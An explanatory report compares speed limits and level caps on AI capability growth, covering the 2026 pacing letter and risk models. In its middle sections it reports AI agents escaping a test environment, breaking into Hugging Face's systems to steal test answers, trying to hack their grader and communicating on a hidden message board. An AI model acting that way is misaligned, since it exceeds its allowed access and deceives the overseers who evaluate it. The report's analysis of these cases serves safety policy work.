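# Governing the speed of AI capability growth rather than its level

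## What is the difference between limiting speed and limiting level?

A speed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) restricts how fast AI systems may improve, but not how capable they may eventually become. A level cap sets a maximum capability that no system may exceed, however quickly developers approach it. Researchers and AI companies have suggested speed limits since 2023, alongside proposals for caps. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a statement asking for the means to deliberately slow the field down.

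Which rule people prefer depends a good deal on what they think the danger is. Supporters of speed limits mostly argue that slower growth gives people time to find and fix faults, while supporters of caps tend to think that some systems are too dangerous to build at any pace.

### Frontier, compute and orders of magnitude

Both kinds of rule concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems, released or not. Capability is what a system can do, and researchers measure it with tests or by the tasks the system completes. It is awkward to write capability into a law, so many proposals instead limit compute, which means either the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to build and run AI or the amount of calculation those chips perform.

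Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Developers create a model in a training run, a long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Outside estimates for the training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

People in the field count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so something that grows by 0.2 OOM a year multiplies by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at 0.7 OOM, or fivefold, a year.

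### Slow growth and continuous growth

Much of the early argument about pace concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expected a gradual takeoff often called it "slow", and the word has caused trouble because it conflates slowness with continuity. Slowness is how long AI takes to get from one level of capability to another, while continuity is how small the jumps in capability are between one system and the next.

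Growth can be both continuous and very fast. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), a forum essay, defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows the path an observer would extrapolate from past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of everything before it. Its example is the generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator. In 2014 these networks produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. This change took only four years, but each paper improved just a little on the last one and used somewhat more compute.

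Measurements of AI agents show the same pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the original data as a smooth trend, with the time horizon of frontier models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Doubling at that rate for six years multiplies the horizon more than a thousandfold. Growth has become faster, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) puts the rate since 2024 at around tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the older estimate.

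Another forum post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, argues that a continuous takeoff might even finish sooner than a jumpy one. If progress is smooth, developers have useful AI at every stage and can use it to build the next system, whereas if it comes in one late leap, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

A limit on yearly growth slows progress, but it keeps jumps small only if developers use their allowance each year. A company that makes no advances for five years under a rising cap could then take five years' growth in a single step.

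### A cap that moves

Both rules have the same mathematical form. Let C(t) be the highest level that a regulator allows in year t, in compute or in some measure of capability. Under a level cap C(t) is a constant. A speed limit on a fixed schedule has the form

C(t) = C(0) × 10^(g × t),

where g is the permitted growth in OOMs a year. A pause is a speed limit of zero for a period: g = 0, with the line drawn where the frontier already stands. A level cap may sit well above the frontier, in which case it restrains nobody for years and then stops everybody.

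The regulator can also adjust the limit as evidence comes in, rather than follow a schedule. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) formally defines this kind of adaptive speed limit as a sequence of caps, one for each date, that satisfies two conditions. First, the cap never falls, because in the paper's model nobody can undo a technology once it has scaled up. Second, the regulator sets each cap using only what it could know by that date, from experience with the technology up to that level and from the passage of time. A firm faces no penalty for staying under the current cap and an infinite penalty for exceeding it.

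A sequence in which every cap is the same number meets both conditions, so a fixed cap is formally a kind of speed limit. The practical differences depend on whether the cap changes and what makes it change.

The most important difference is what happens when nobody makes a decision. A level cap stays where it is, so anyone who wants more capability has to make the case for raising it. Under a scheduled speed limit, the permitted level rises automatically, so anyone who wants it to stop has to justify stopping it. A limit that moves only on evidence falls between the two, and the more evidence the regulator demands, the closer it is to a plain cap.

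### A level rule and a speed rule

The physicist Anthony Aguirre works out a level rule in some detail in *Close the Gates* (2024). He argues that humanity should not build general-purpose AI that outperforms people across nearly all tasks, "Not now, perhaps not ever", and proposes an indefinite hard limit on the compute that goes into any one neural network, along with a second limit on the rate at which a system runs. The first version of the essay gives example caps of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running. The expanded 2025 version starts with higher caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, which was more than any system had used at the time, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running.

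Aguirre proposes capping compute because it tracks capability fairly well, auditors can count it, and large amounts of it are scarce and hard to make, like enriched uranium. The plan begins with the US government asking companies to stop any training run above the cap. The next steps are registration of large runs and chips that need regular permission to keep calculating, followed by a treaty and an international agency. Aguirre calls the first step a "pause", but in this report's terms it limits level, because development below the cap continues.

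The agency could raise the cap if that proved safe, at the standard of something like a mathematical guarantee, but everything above the cap would stay prohibited until governments agreed to lift it. The agency could also lower the cap, and would probably have to as systems came to need less compute for the same performance. Aguirre cites an estimate that image-recognition systems needed 2.5 times less compute each year to reach the same performance. If general systems improved at that rate, developers working at an unchanged cap would still gain the equivalent of 0.4 OOM of compute a year. A fixed compute cap would then limit the speed of capability growth rather loosely, and the agency would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability at the same level.

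Some level rules limit a named capability rather than compute. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, collected over 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signers wanted the ban to stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead.

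The standard example of a numerical speed limit is a 2023 forum post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which proposes that humanity keep growth in the compute used for training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. Jaime Sevilla had suggested the figure, which matches the growth rate of machine learning before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. The cap is 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, so for year t it is 10^(24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)). The post sets the starting date in the past so that nobody can get a looser limit by dragging out negotiations. It also counts better algorithms as extra compute, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the official footprint of a model that uses it.

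Small differences in the yearly growth rate become very large over a decade. Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year adds up to 2 OOM in ten years, a factor of 100. Doubling every six months gives twenty doublings, a factor of just over a million.

| Growth path | OOM a year | Factor each year | Doubling time | Factor in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.2 OOM target | 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months | 100 |
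| Training compute, as estimated in the 2023 post | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7 months | 100,000 |
| Doubling every six months | 0.6 | 4 | 6 months | about 1 million |
| Training compute since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 0.7 | 5 | 5.2 months | about 10 million |

On this schedule, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until March 2029. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. It does not reach 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's later cap, until 2037. The speed limit is much stricter than that cap until then and looser afterwards, so limiting speed is not necessarily the milder policy.

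Some readers of the post worried that unused chips would accumulate under the limit. Another doubted that companies without their own GPT-4 would accept second-class status until 2029. The sharpest comment came from a reader who pointed out that the proposal's model, the 2 °C target in the Paris climate agreement, limits the level of warming rather than the rise per decade. This reader would have preferred a moratorium until the science of AI had made measurable progress.

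### From forum posts to an open letter

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a speed limit in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. One way to coordinate the leading projects, they wrote, was a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", backed by a new international organisation. They gave no figure. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own successors.

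By mid-2026 that point looked close, and "pacing" had become the usual word for deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. In early July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

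The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, after that disclosure. Its signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

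A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) issued a statement of support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early tally by company: 546 people from Anthropic (nearly a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Elon Musk's AI company was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

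The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask for an immediate pause or for any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The letter contains no rate, cap or date, and that vagueness helped it attract so many signers. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and the same tools would work for either. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime advocate of stopping, complained that the wording was far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilisation.

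The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon pushed for more. In a letter published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. They did not name a growth rate either, but wrote that the companies should work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

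## Why would slower growth let people find and fix problems?

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Supporters of speed limits want AI developers to have time to do this. If systems improve slowly, developers can fix a fault in one system before they build a much stronger one with the same fault. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic reasoning in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: safety research takes time, and without enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, people will eventually build something that destroys them.

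The argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous faults first appear in a weaker form, in systems that cannot yet do great harm.
2. Someone notices them.
3. Researchers can find a remedy in the time available.
4. The remedy still works on the next, stronger system.

Slower growth mainly gives people longer to notice a fault and look for a remedy. It may also help a remedy for one system work on the next, since successive systems differ less when growth is slow and steady. It cannot make faults appear early, because that depends on how AI systems work.

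### How much capability grows during a correction

Correction time is the time from the first sign of a fault to a working remedy. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that correction takes C months. By the time the remedy is ready, capability has multiplied by

2^(C/D).

If a problem takes four months to fix and capability doubles every twelve months, systems will be 1.26 times as capable by the time it is fixed as they were when it first showed. If capability doubles every three months, they will be 2.52 times as capable.

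METR's time horizon suggests realistic values for D of about seven months on the trend up to 2025 and 3.6 months at the more recent rate of tenfold growth a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a 4-month correction | Growth in a 12-month correction | Growth in a 24-month correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 1.49 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 3.6 months (METR, since 2024) | 2.15 | 10 | 100 |
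| 3 months | 2.52 | 16 | 256 |

Slowing growth matters much more when problems take a long time to correct. Lengthening the doubling time from three months to twelve halves the growth during a four-month correction, but cuts it by a factor of 64 during a two-year correction.

A regulator could also start with the amount of growth it would accept during a correction and calculate the speed limit from that. If a correction takes time C, keeping growth within a factor k requires a doubling time of at least C / log₂(k). To limit growth to 50% during a four-month correction, capability must double no faster than every 6.8 months. If the correction takes a year, the minimum doubling time is 20.5 months. The right speed limit depends heavily on how long corrections actually take, and staged releases of AI provide some evidence about that.

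The formula measures how much capability changes, not how much danger people are in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time people need to assess them and respond. Even when the response takes longer than the interval, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the system back until better controls are ready. A developer that stops training stronger systems when it finds a fault also reduces its own capability growth to zero while it corrects the fault.

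The calculation also assumes that correction takes the same number of months however fast capability grows. This could be wrong, because AI can speed up safety research too. If AI cut the correction time from four months to one while cutting the doubling time from twelve months to three, capability would still grow by a factor of 1.26 during a correction. A slowdown that delayed safety and capability research equally would gain nothing.

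*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect safety to lag behind capability. Safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour, so safety research may be harder to automate. Automation may also leave important human and institutional processes as slow as before. In that case C falls less than D, and slowing capability growth helps.

### Do faults appear early, and does anyone notice?

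The main evidence that dangerous faults appear early is the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Amodei worries that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

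As Amodei describes the incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He also thinks that in 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

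The correction argument depends on early warnings like this one. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, it multiplies by 3.2 to 10 in the 6 to 12 months that Amodei mentions. If it only doubled each year, the same growth would take 20 to 40 months. This is a rough estimate of how much time a slowdown might add, because the ability to hijack computers may not grow in step with the time horizon.

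Even if people can see one fault, they may not be able to see every dangerous one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 km/h does not help a driver who cannot see the edge.

The same incident gives much less reason to expect that people will notice problems. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack, although its staff could have seen signs of it well before then.

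Correction time includes the months before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a fault goes unnoticed for four months and the remedy takes another four. Over those eight months, capability grows 1.6-fold if it doubles every year, and 6.3-fold if it doubles every three months. Slower growth limits how far capability gets in the meantime, but it does not make anyone look for faults, and a slow company with poor monitoring could miss one for just as long as a fast company. This is partly why Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company.

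### Can researchers find a remedy, and does it last?

Extra months are useful only if safety researchers use them to reduce risk, and nobody has measured how quickly they do so. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) builds a model around this unknown rate and calls it the productivity of safety research. Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the monthly chance of catastrophe.

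In the paper's worked scenario, the final system without any protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If research were half as productive, the total would be about 34 months, which is more than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development, including a year of delay. Gan bases these numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that a plausible delay could be ample or too short depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

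The result also depends on how the laboratory uses its compute during a pause. Gan's scenario starts with a laboratory that puts half its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Under one pause that the AI Futures Project has outlined, all the compute would go to customers, leaving none for safety research, so the pause would produce no new protection. Gan also considers a pause of the same length that does produce new protection, because the compute used for capability research moves to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 55%.

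A remedy then has to work on the next system. Gan assumes that what researchers learn now will keep protecting later, stronger models. That assumption fails if the remedy removes only the visible symptom. For example, a developer might train a model until it stops attacking its grader in tests, but a more capable successor might do it again in a situation the tests did not cover. The developer would then have to find a new fault, probably one that is harder to notice.

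Carlsmith would prefer restraint to apply again at each new level of capability, with developers meeting a safety standard before they move on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and after which the race resumes as before. His approach is hard to combine with a speed limit on a fixed schedule, which lets developers take the next step whether or not the last remedy worked. A limit that changes only in response to evidence fits his argument better.

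### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Opponents of slowing down have often asked what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying these risks in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

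He thinks the objection no longer holds, because current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Under his proposal, companies would keep building stronger models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one.

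Slower growth would help people find and fix problems because researchers now have real misbehaviour to study and can test whether a remedy stops it. It is less clear that a year or two would be enough.

The comparison with bacteria also creates a difficulty for Amodei. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about systems far beyond human ability from the models of 2026. He could reply that today's models already deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study the relevant faults now even if later versions are stronger. That seems fair for faults people have already seen, but it is weaker for any fault that depends on an ability no current system has.

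If stronger models are better research subjects, safety research keeps getting more productive as models improve, so a company can always argue that the best time to slow down is a little later. Gan allows for this in the model, but notes that waiting leaves no protection against earlier dangers, and a late pause cannot repair what went wrong before it began.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to be the most valuable, because researchers would reach the easiest results first, and he thinks a well-coordinated world would restrain superintelligence for several years. On his view, a year or two would be well worth having but might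 leave a lot of risk.

The measures Amodei has since quantified would gain much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if it continued throughout takeoff. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but a two-month delay would provide only half the time needed for a four-month correction.

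Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint also seems to apply to the length of the slowdown, since Amodei gives good reasons to think alignment researchers would benefit from more time but doesn't estimate how much they need.

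### Letting the economy catch up

Alignment research is only one use of extra time. The July open letter also mentions security measures and stronger oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). In 2023, when models may have been too weak to study, supporters of the 0.2 OOM target already had a different reason for slower growth. They argued that an economy can absorb new technology only at a limited rate, and that AI had already exceeded that rate.

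One argument for slower growth is that economies adjust slowly. Employees have contracts, companies take time to change their prices and hiring, and students spend years training for a particular job. Suppose a new chatbot makes office workers more productive. Companies produce more, some people change jobs, new businesses open, and after some years most people are better off. But if a much stronger chatbot arrives three months after the first, the economy has not finished adjusting. People then get the disruption of both, including unemployment and new kinds of fraud, without much extra benefit.

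The supporters guessed that adjusting to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would take 5 to 10 years. They based this on how long people stay in jobs, how often voters replace politicians and how long large government projects take. On that view, society would have been no worse off if OpenAI had waited until between 2028 and 2033 to release GPT-4.

Critics at the time found several problems with this. The most serious is that adjustment periods overlap. A company that has not yet adopted GPT-3.5 can go straight to GPT-4, much as many developing countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. Releasing the stronger model early may even save money, because fewer companies spend years adapting their work to a tool that will soon be out of date.

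The claim that a faster release brings no extra benefit is also too strong. Many people can use a better model on the day it comes out, even if the whole economy takes a decade to reorganise around it. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Those companies adopt AI faster than almost anyone else, so they are a poor guide to the average employer, but they clearly gained from stronger models well before 5 to 10 years had passed.

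The speed of adjustment can also change. Countries that industrialised late could copy solutions from those that went first, and AI might help people to retrain or reorganise their work. Even if 5 to 10 years were the right time to allow for adjusting to one chatbot, it would not follow that compute should grow by 0.2 OOM a year, because the supporters did not derive that figure from anything about labour markets.

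A more modest version of the argument withstands these objections. If a technology is going to put many people out of work, it is probably better for this to happen over ten years than over one, because schools, employers and governments have more time to help. Unlike the safety argument, this one holds even if AI systems have no faults. It is also mainly a reason to slow the release and adoption of AI, since an unreleased model displaces few workers outside the laboratory. Safety researchers, however, may need access to strong models long before the public gets them.

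### Institutions and public deliberation

Governments also need time, usually more than engineers do. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If a legislature needs two years to respond to a new danger, capability would grow fourfold in that time if it doubled every year, and a hundredfold if it grew as fast as the time horizon has recently. Lawmakers could benefit greatly even from a slowdown that helps engineers only a little, though a year or two might give them only enough time to pass one law.

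Public deliberation is harder to fit into the correction argument, because people are deciding whether they want AI and what kind, rather than repairing a known fault. The process has no clear end, since there is no fix that can be shown to work. Amodei thinks society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would allow more time for the debate this requires.

More time does not by itself give the public any say. The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If the companies choose the pace, people could spend two extra years debating AI and still have no way to act on what they decide. For example, they might decide they want a pause, which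 Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable.

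## Does a slower path lower total risk?

Slowing down gives people more time to correct faults, but they spend that time living with AI systems that may already be dangerous. If a system has some chance each month of escaping human control, taking an extra year to build a safer successor exposes people to that chance twelve more times. A slower path lowers total risk only if safety work in the meantime removes more risk than the extra exposure adds.

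### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk grows the longer the world stays in a given condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2050 than by 2040, because there are ten more years in which it could happen. Step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes.

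For AI, state risk is the danger of having systems of a certain capability in use. A faulty system has another chance each month to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain. A climber faces cold and thin air each day at high altitude, and may fall on any stretch of the climb, however long that stretch takes.

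A slower path passes through the same capability levels over a longer time. This raises state risk, which accumulates with time spent in a dangerous situation, and leaves step risk, which comes from the transitions themselves, unchanged. Slowing down therefore increases total risk if nothing else changes. Supporters of speed limits mostly expect safety knowledge to grow in the extra time, which would reduce both kinds of risk.

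### A worked example

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

Suppose state risk is 0.01 a month, and the risks from all the steps between today's systems and some final level add up to 0.20. Suppose also that the danger ends once a developer reaches that level. A fast developer gets there in 10 months and a slow one in 20.

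If nobody learns anything during the climb, the fast climb has a cumulative hazard of 10 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the slow climb has 20 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.40. Slowing down would therefore raise the probability of catastrophe from 25.9% to 33.0%.

Now suppose that safety research halves the hazard every n months. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over T months, the cumulative hazard is

H = (0.01 + 0.20/T) × (n / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/n)).

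The first bracket is the monthly hazard without any protection. The rest of the formula converts the T months of falling hazard into the equivalent number of months at the original hazard.

| Safety research | 10-month climb | 20-month climb | Wait 10 months, then climb for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.30 (25.9%) | 0.40 (33.0%) | 0.40 (33.0%) |
| Hazard halves every 10 months | 0.216 (19.5%) | 0.216 (19.5%) | 0.180 (16.5%) |
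| Hazard halves every 5 months | 0.162 (15.0%) | 0.135 (12.7%) | 0.095 (9.0%) |

When the hazard halves every ten months, the fast and slow climbs are equally dangerous. When it halves every five months, the slow climb is safer, because the hazard falls 16-fold during it, compared with fourfold during the fast one.

In the last column, the developer also takes 20 months but spends the first ten only on safety research, without raising capability. If that research reduces risk at all, this is safer than raising capability slowly throughout, because the developer takes every step with at least ten months of research already done. The same delay can therefore reduce risk by quite different amounts depending on when it happens.

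Gan gives a simple test for adding a short pause to a path. Let m be the fraction of all later hazard that a month of research removes, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. The pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w.

In the middle row of the table, waiting a month at the start of the fast climb has a benefit of about 0.069 × 0.216 = 0.015 and a harm of 0.010, so it is worthwhile. Near the top of the climb, there is little hazard left to avoid, so the same wait does more harm than good.

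### A monthly ceiling and a deadline

Gan builds these pieces into a model of a single AI laboratory during takeoff. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk per month of running a system of capability F. The step risk per unit of capability is k(F), and multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives the step risk per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of risk. In the worked example, all months were equally dangerous to begin with, as were all steps, but in Gan's scenario both h and k rise steeply with capability.

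A regulator in this model promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no level of capability by more than a set number of months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the laboratory. Gan sets this deadline at 12 months, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

At full speed, the climb in capability takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The regulator's ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies, and a laboratory at full speed exceeds it shortly after month 13.

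Gan's main policy resembles the last column of the table above. For a year, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and its capability stands still. It then follows its original path one year late. Its total compute has grown in the meantime, so this takes a much smaller share, and the rest goes to safety. Capability stops rising at month 30, with an 8% chance of catastrophe.

That 8% assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's baseline, the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps both promises. At baseline productivity, the risk is 2%. The 75% risk at full speed also assumes baseline productivity and would be higher if research were less productive, so comparing 8% with 75% understates how much the policy reduces risk in the model.

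Customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the first two years of AI services but only 13% of the five-year total. The five-year loss is smaller because compute and models improve so quickly that the first two years make up only about 7% of that total. Gan does not adjust these figures for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. With a 75% risk at full speed, that omission makes the loss from delay look larger than it is.

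A laboratory can keep both promises and still face a high risk of catastrophe. If it stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, that risk would be 77%. Gan also simulates a laboratory that develops normally until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down, moving the freed compute into safety research. At baseline productivity, this laboratory keeps both promises and uses the same year of delay, but its risk is 64.5%, compared with 2% for the laboratory that learns first. By the time the ceiling forces it to slow down, its systems are already dangerous, and it has missed the months when waiting added little risk. In this scenario, adding a month at the start, with the usual level of safety research, lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117, while adding one after about month 16 raises it.

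### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, as is the estimate that third-party assessment of each company's risk, with a government cap, would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. The resulting baseline is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so it depends on a judgement about the effect of regulation. The even split between state risk and step risk is Gan's own assumption.

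Surveys of AI researchers put the danger far lower, with median probabilities of 5% to 10%, according to Gan. A lower starting figure does not change how productive research has to be, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. A slower takeoff does considerably change how much customers lose. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, customers wait 48 months under the same policy and lose 43% of five-year services.

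### If safety research is less productive

The regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the baseline. If it is more than 0.69 times as productive, the regulator can keep both by learning first. Gan's results do not establish whether the regulator can keep both between those figures.

Research must be more productive if early knowledge carries over poorly. If half of that knowledge is useless by the time the strongest systems arrive, learning first needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as the baseline, and the plan would fail even under the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan therefore thinks the most useful things to measure are how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge transfers to stronger models.

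A regulator could keep the ceiling and drop the deadline. The table shows Gan's results for the laboratory that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling. Before any safety work, the systems are equally dangerous in every row, so weaker safety research also raises the risk at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
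| Baseline | 75% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half the baseline | 93.5% | 88.1% | 33 months |
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 98.6% | 76 months |

In the bottom row, the ceiling causes more than six years of delay and leaves the world slightly worse off, because a low monthly hazard adds up when it lasts for years.

In the extreme case where research produces no safety, Gan proves that a constant cut in the share of compute for capability research always raises total risk, because the laboratory spends longer at every capability level. In the scenario, a cut large enough to add a year raises the risk from 75% to about 80%. An early pause can still lower the risk slightly, but only because growing compute lets a laboratory that starts late catch up.

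If safety research barely works, reaching the same capability level slowly is close to the worst policy available, although people who are pessimistic about alignment often favour slowing down. Someone who believes safety research barely works should prefer a level cap or a permanent stop, and then has to worry about the state risk of remaining at that level.

### Does faster growth make the world safer?

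Gan's model covers a year or two of AI development and leaves out any danger after capability stops growing. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider all technology over the whole future, and mostly favour faster progress.

They begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If the hazard at that level is δ(A), the cumulative hazard is

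H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The contribution of each level of technology to total risk is its hazard divided by the speed at which the world passes through it, so faster growth reduces every contribution. If technology eventually drives the hazard towards zero quickly enough, faster growth raises the chance of survival. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth cannot make it more likely.

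Stopping is eventually fatal in this model, because under any constant hazard the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

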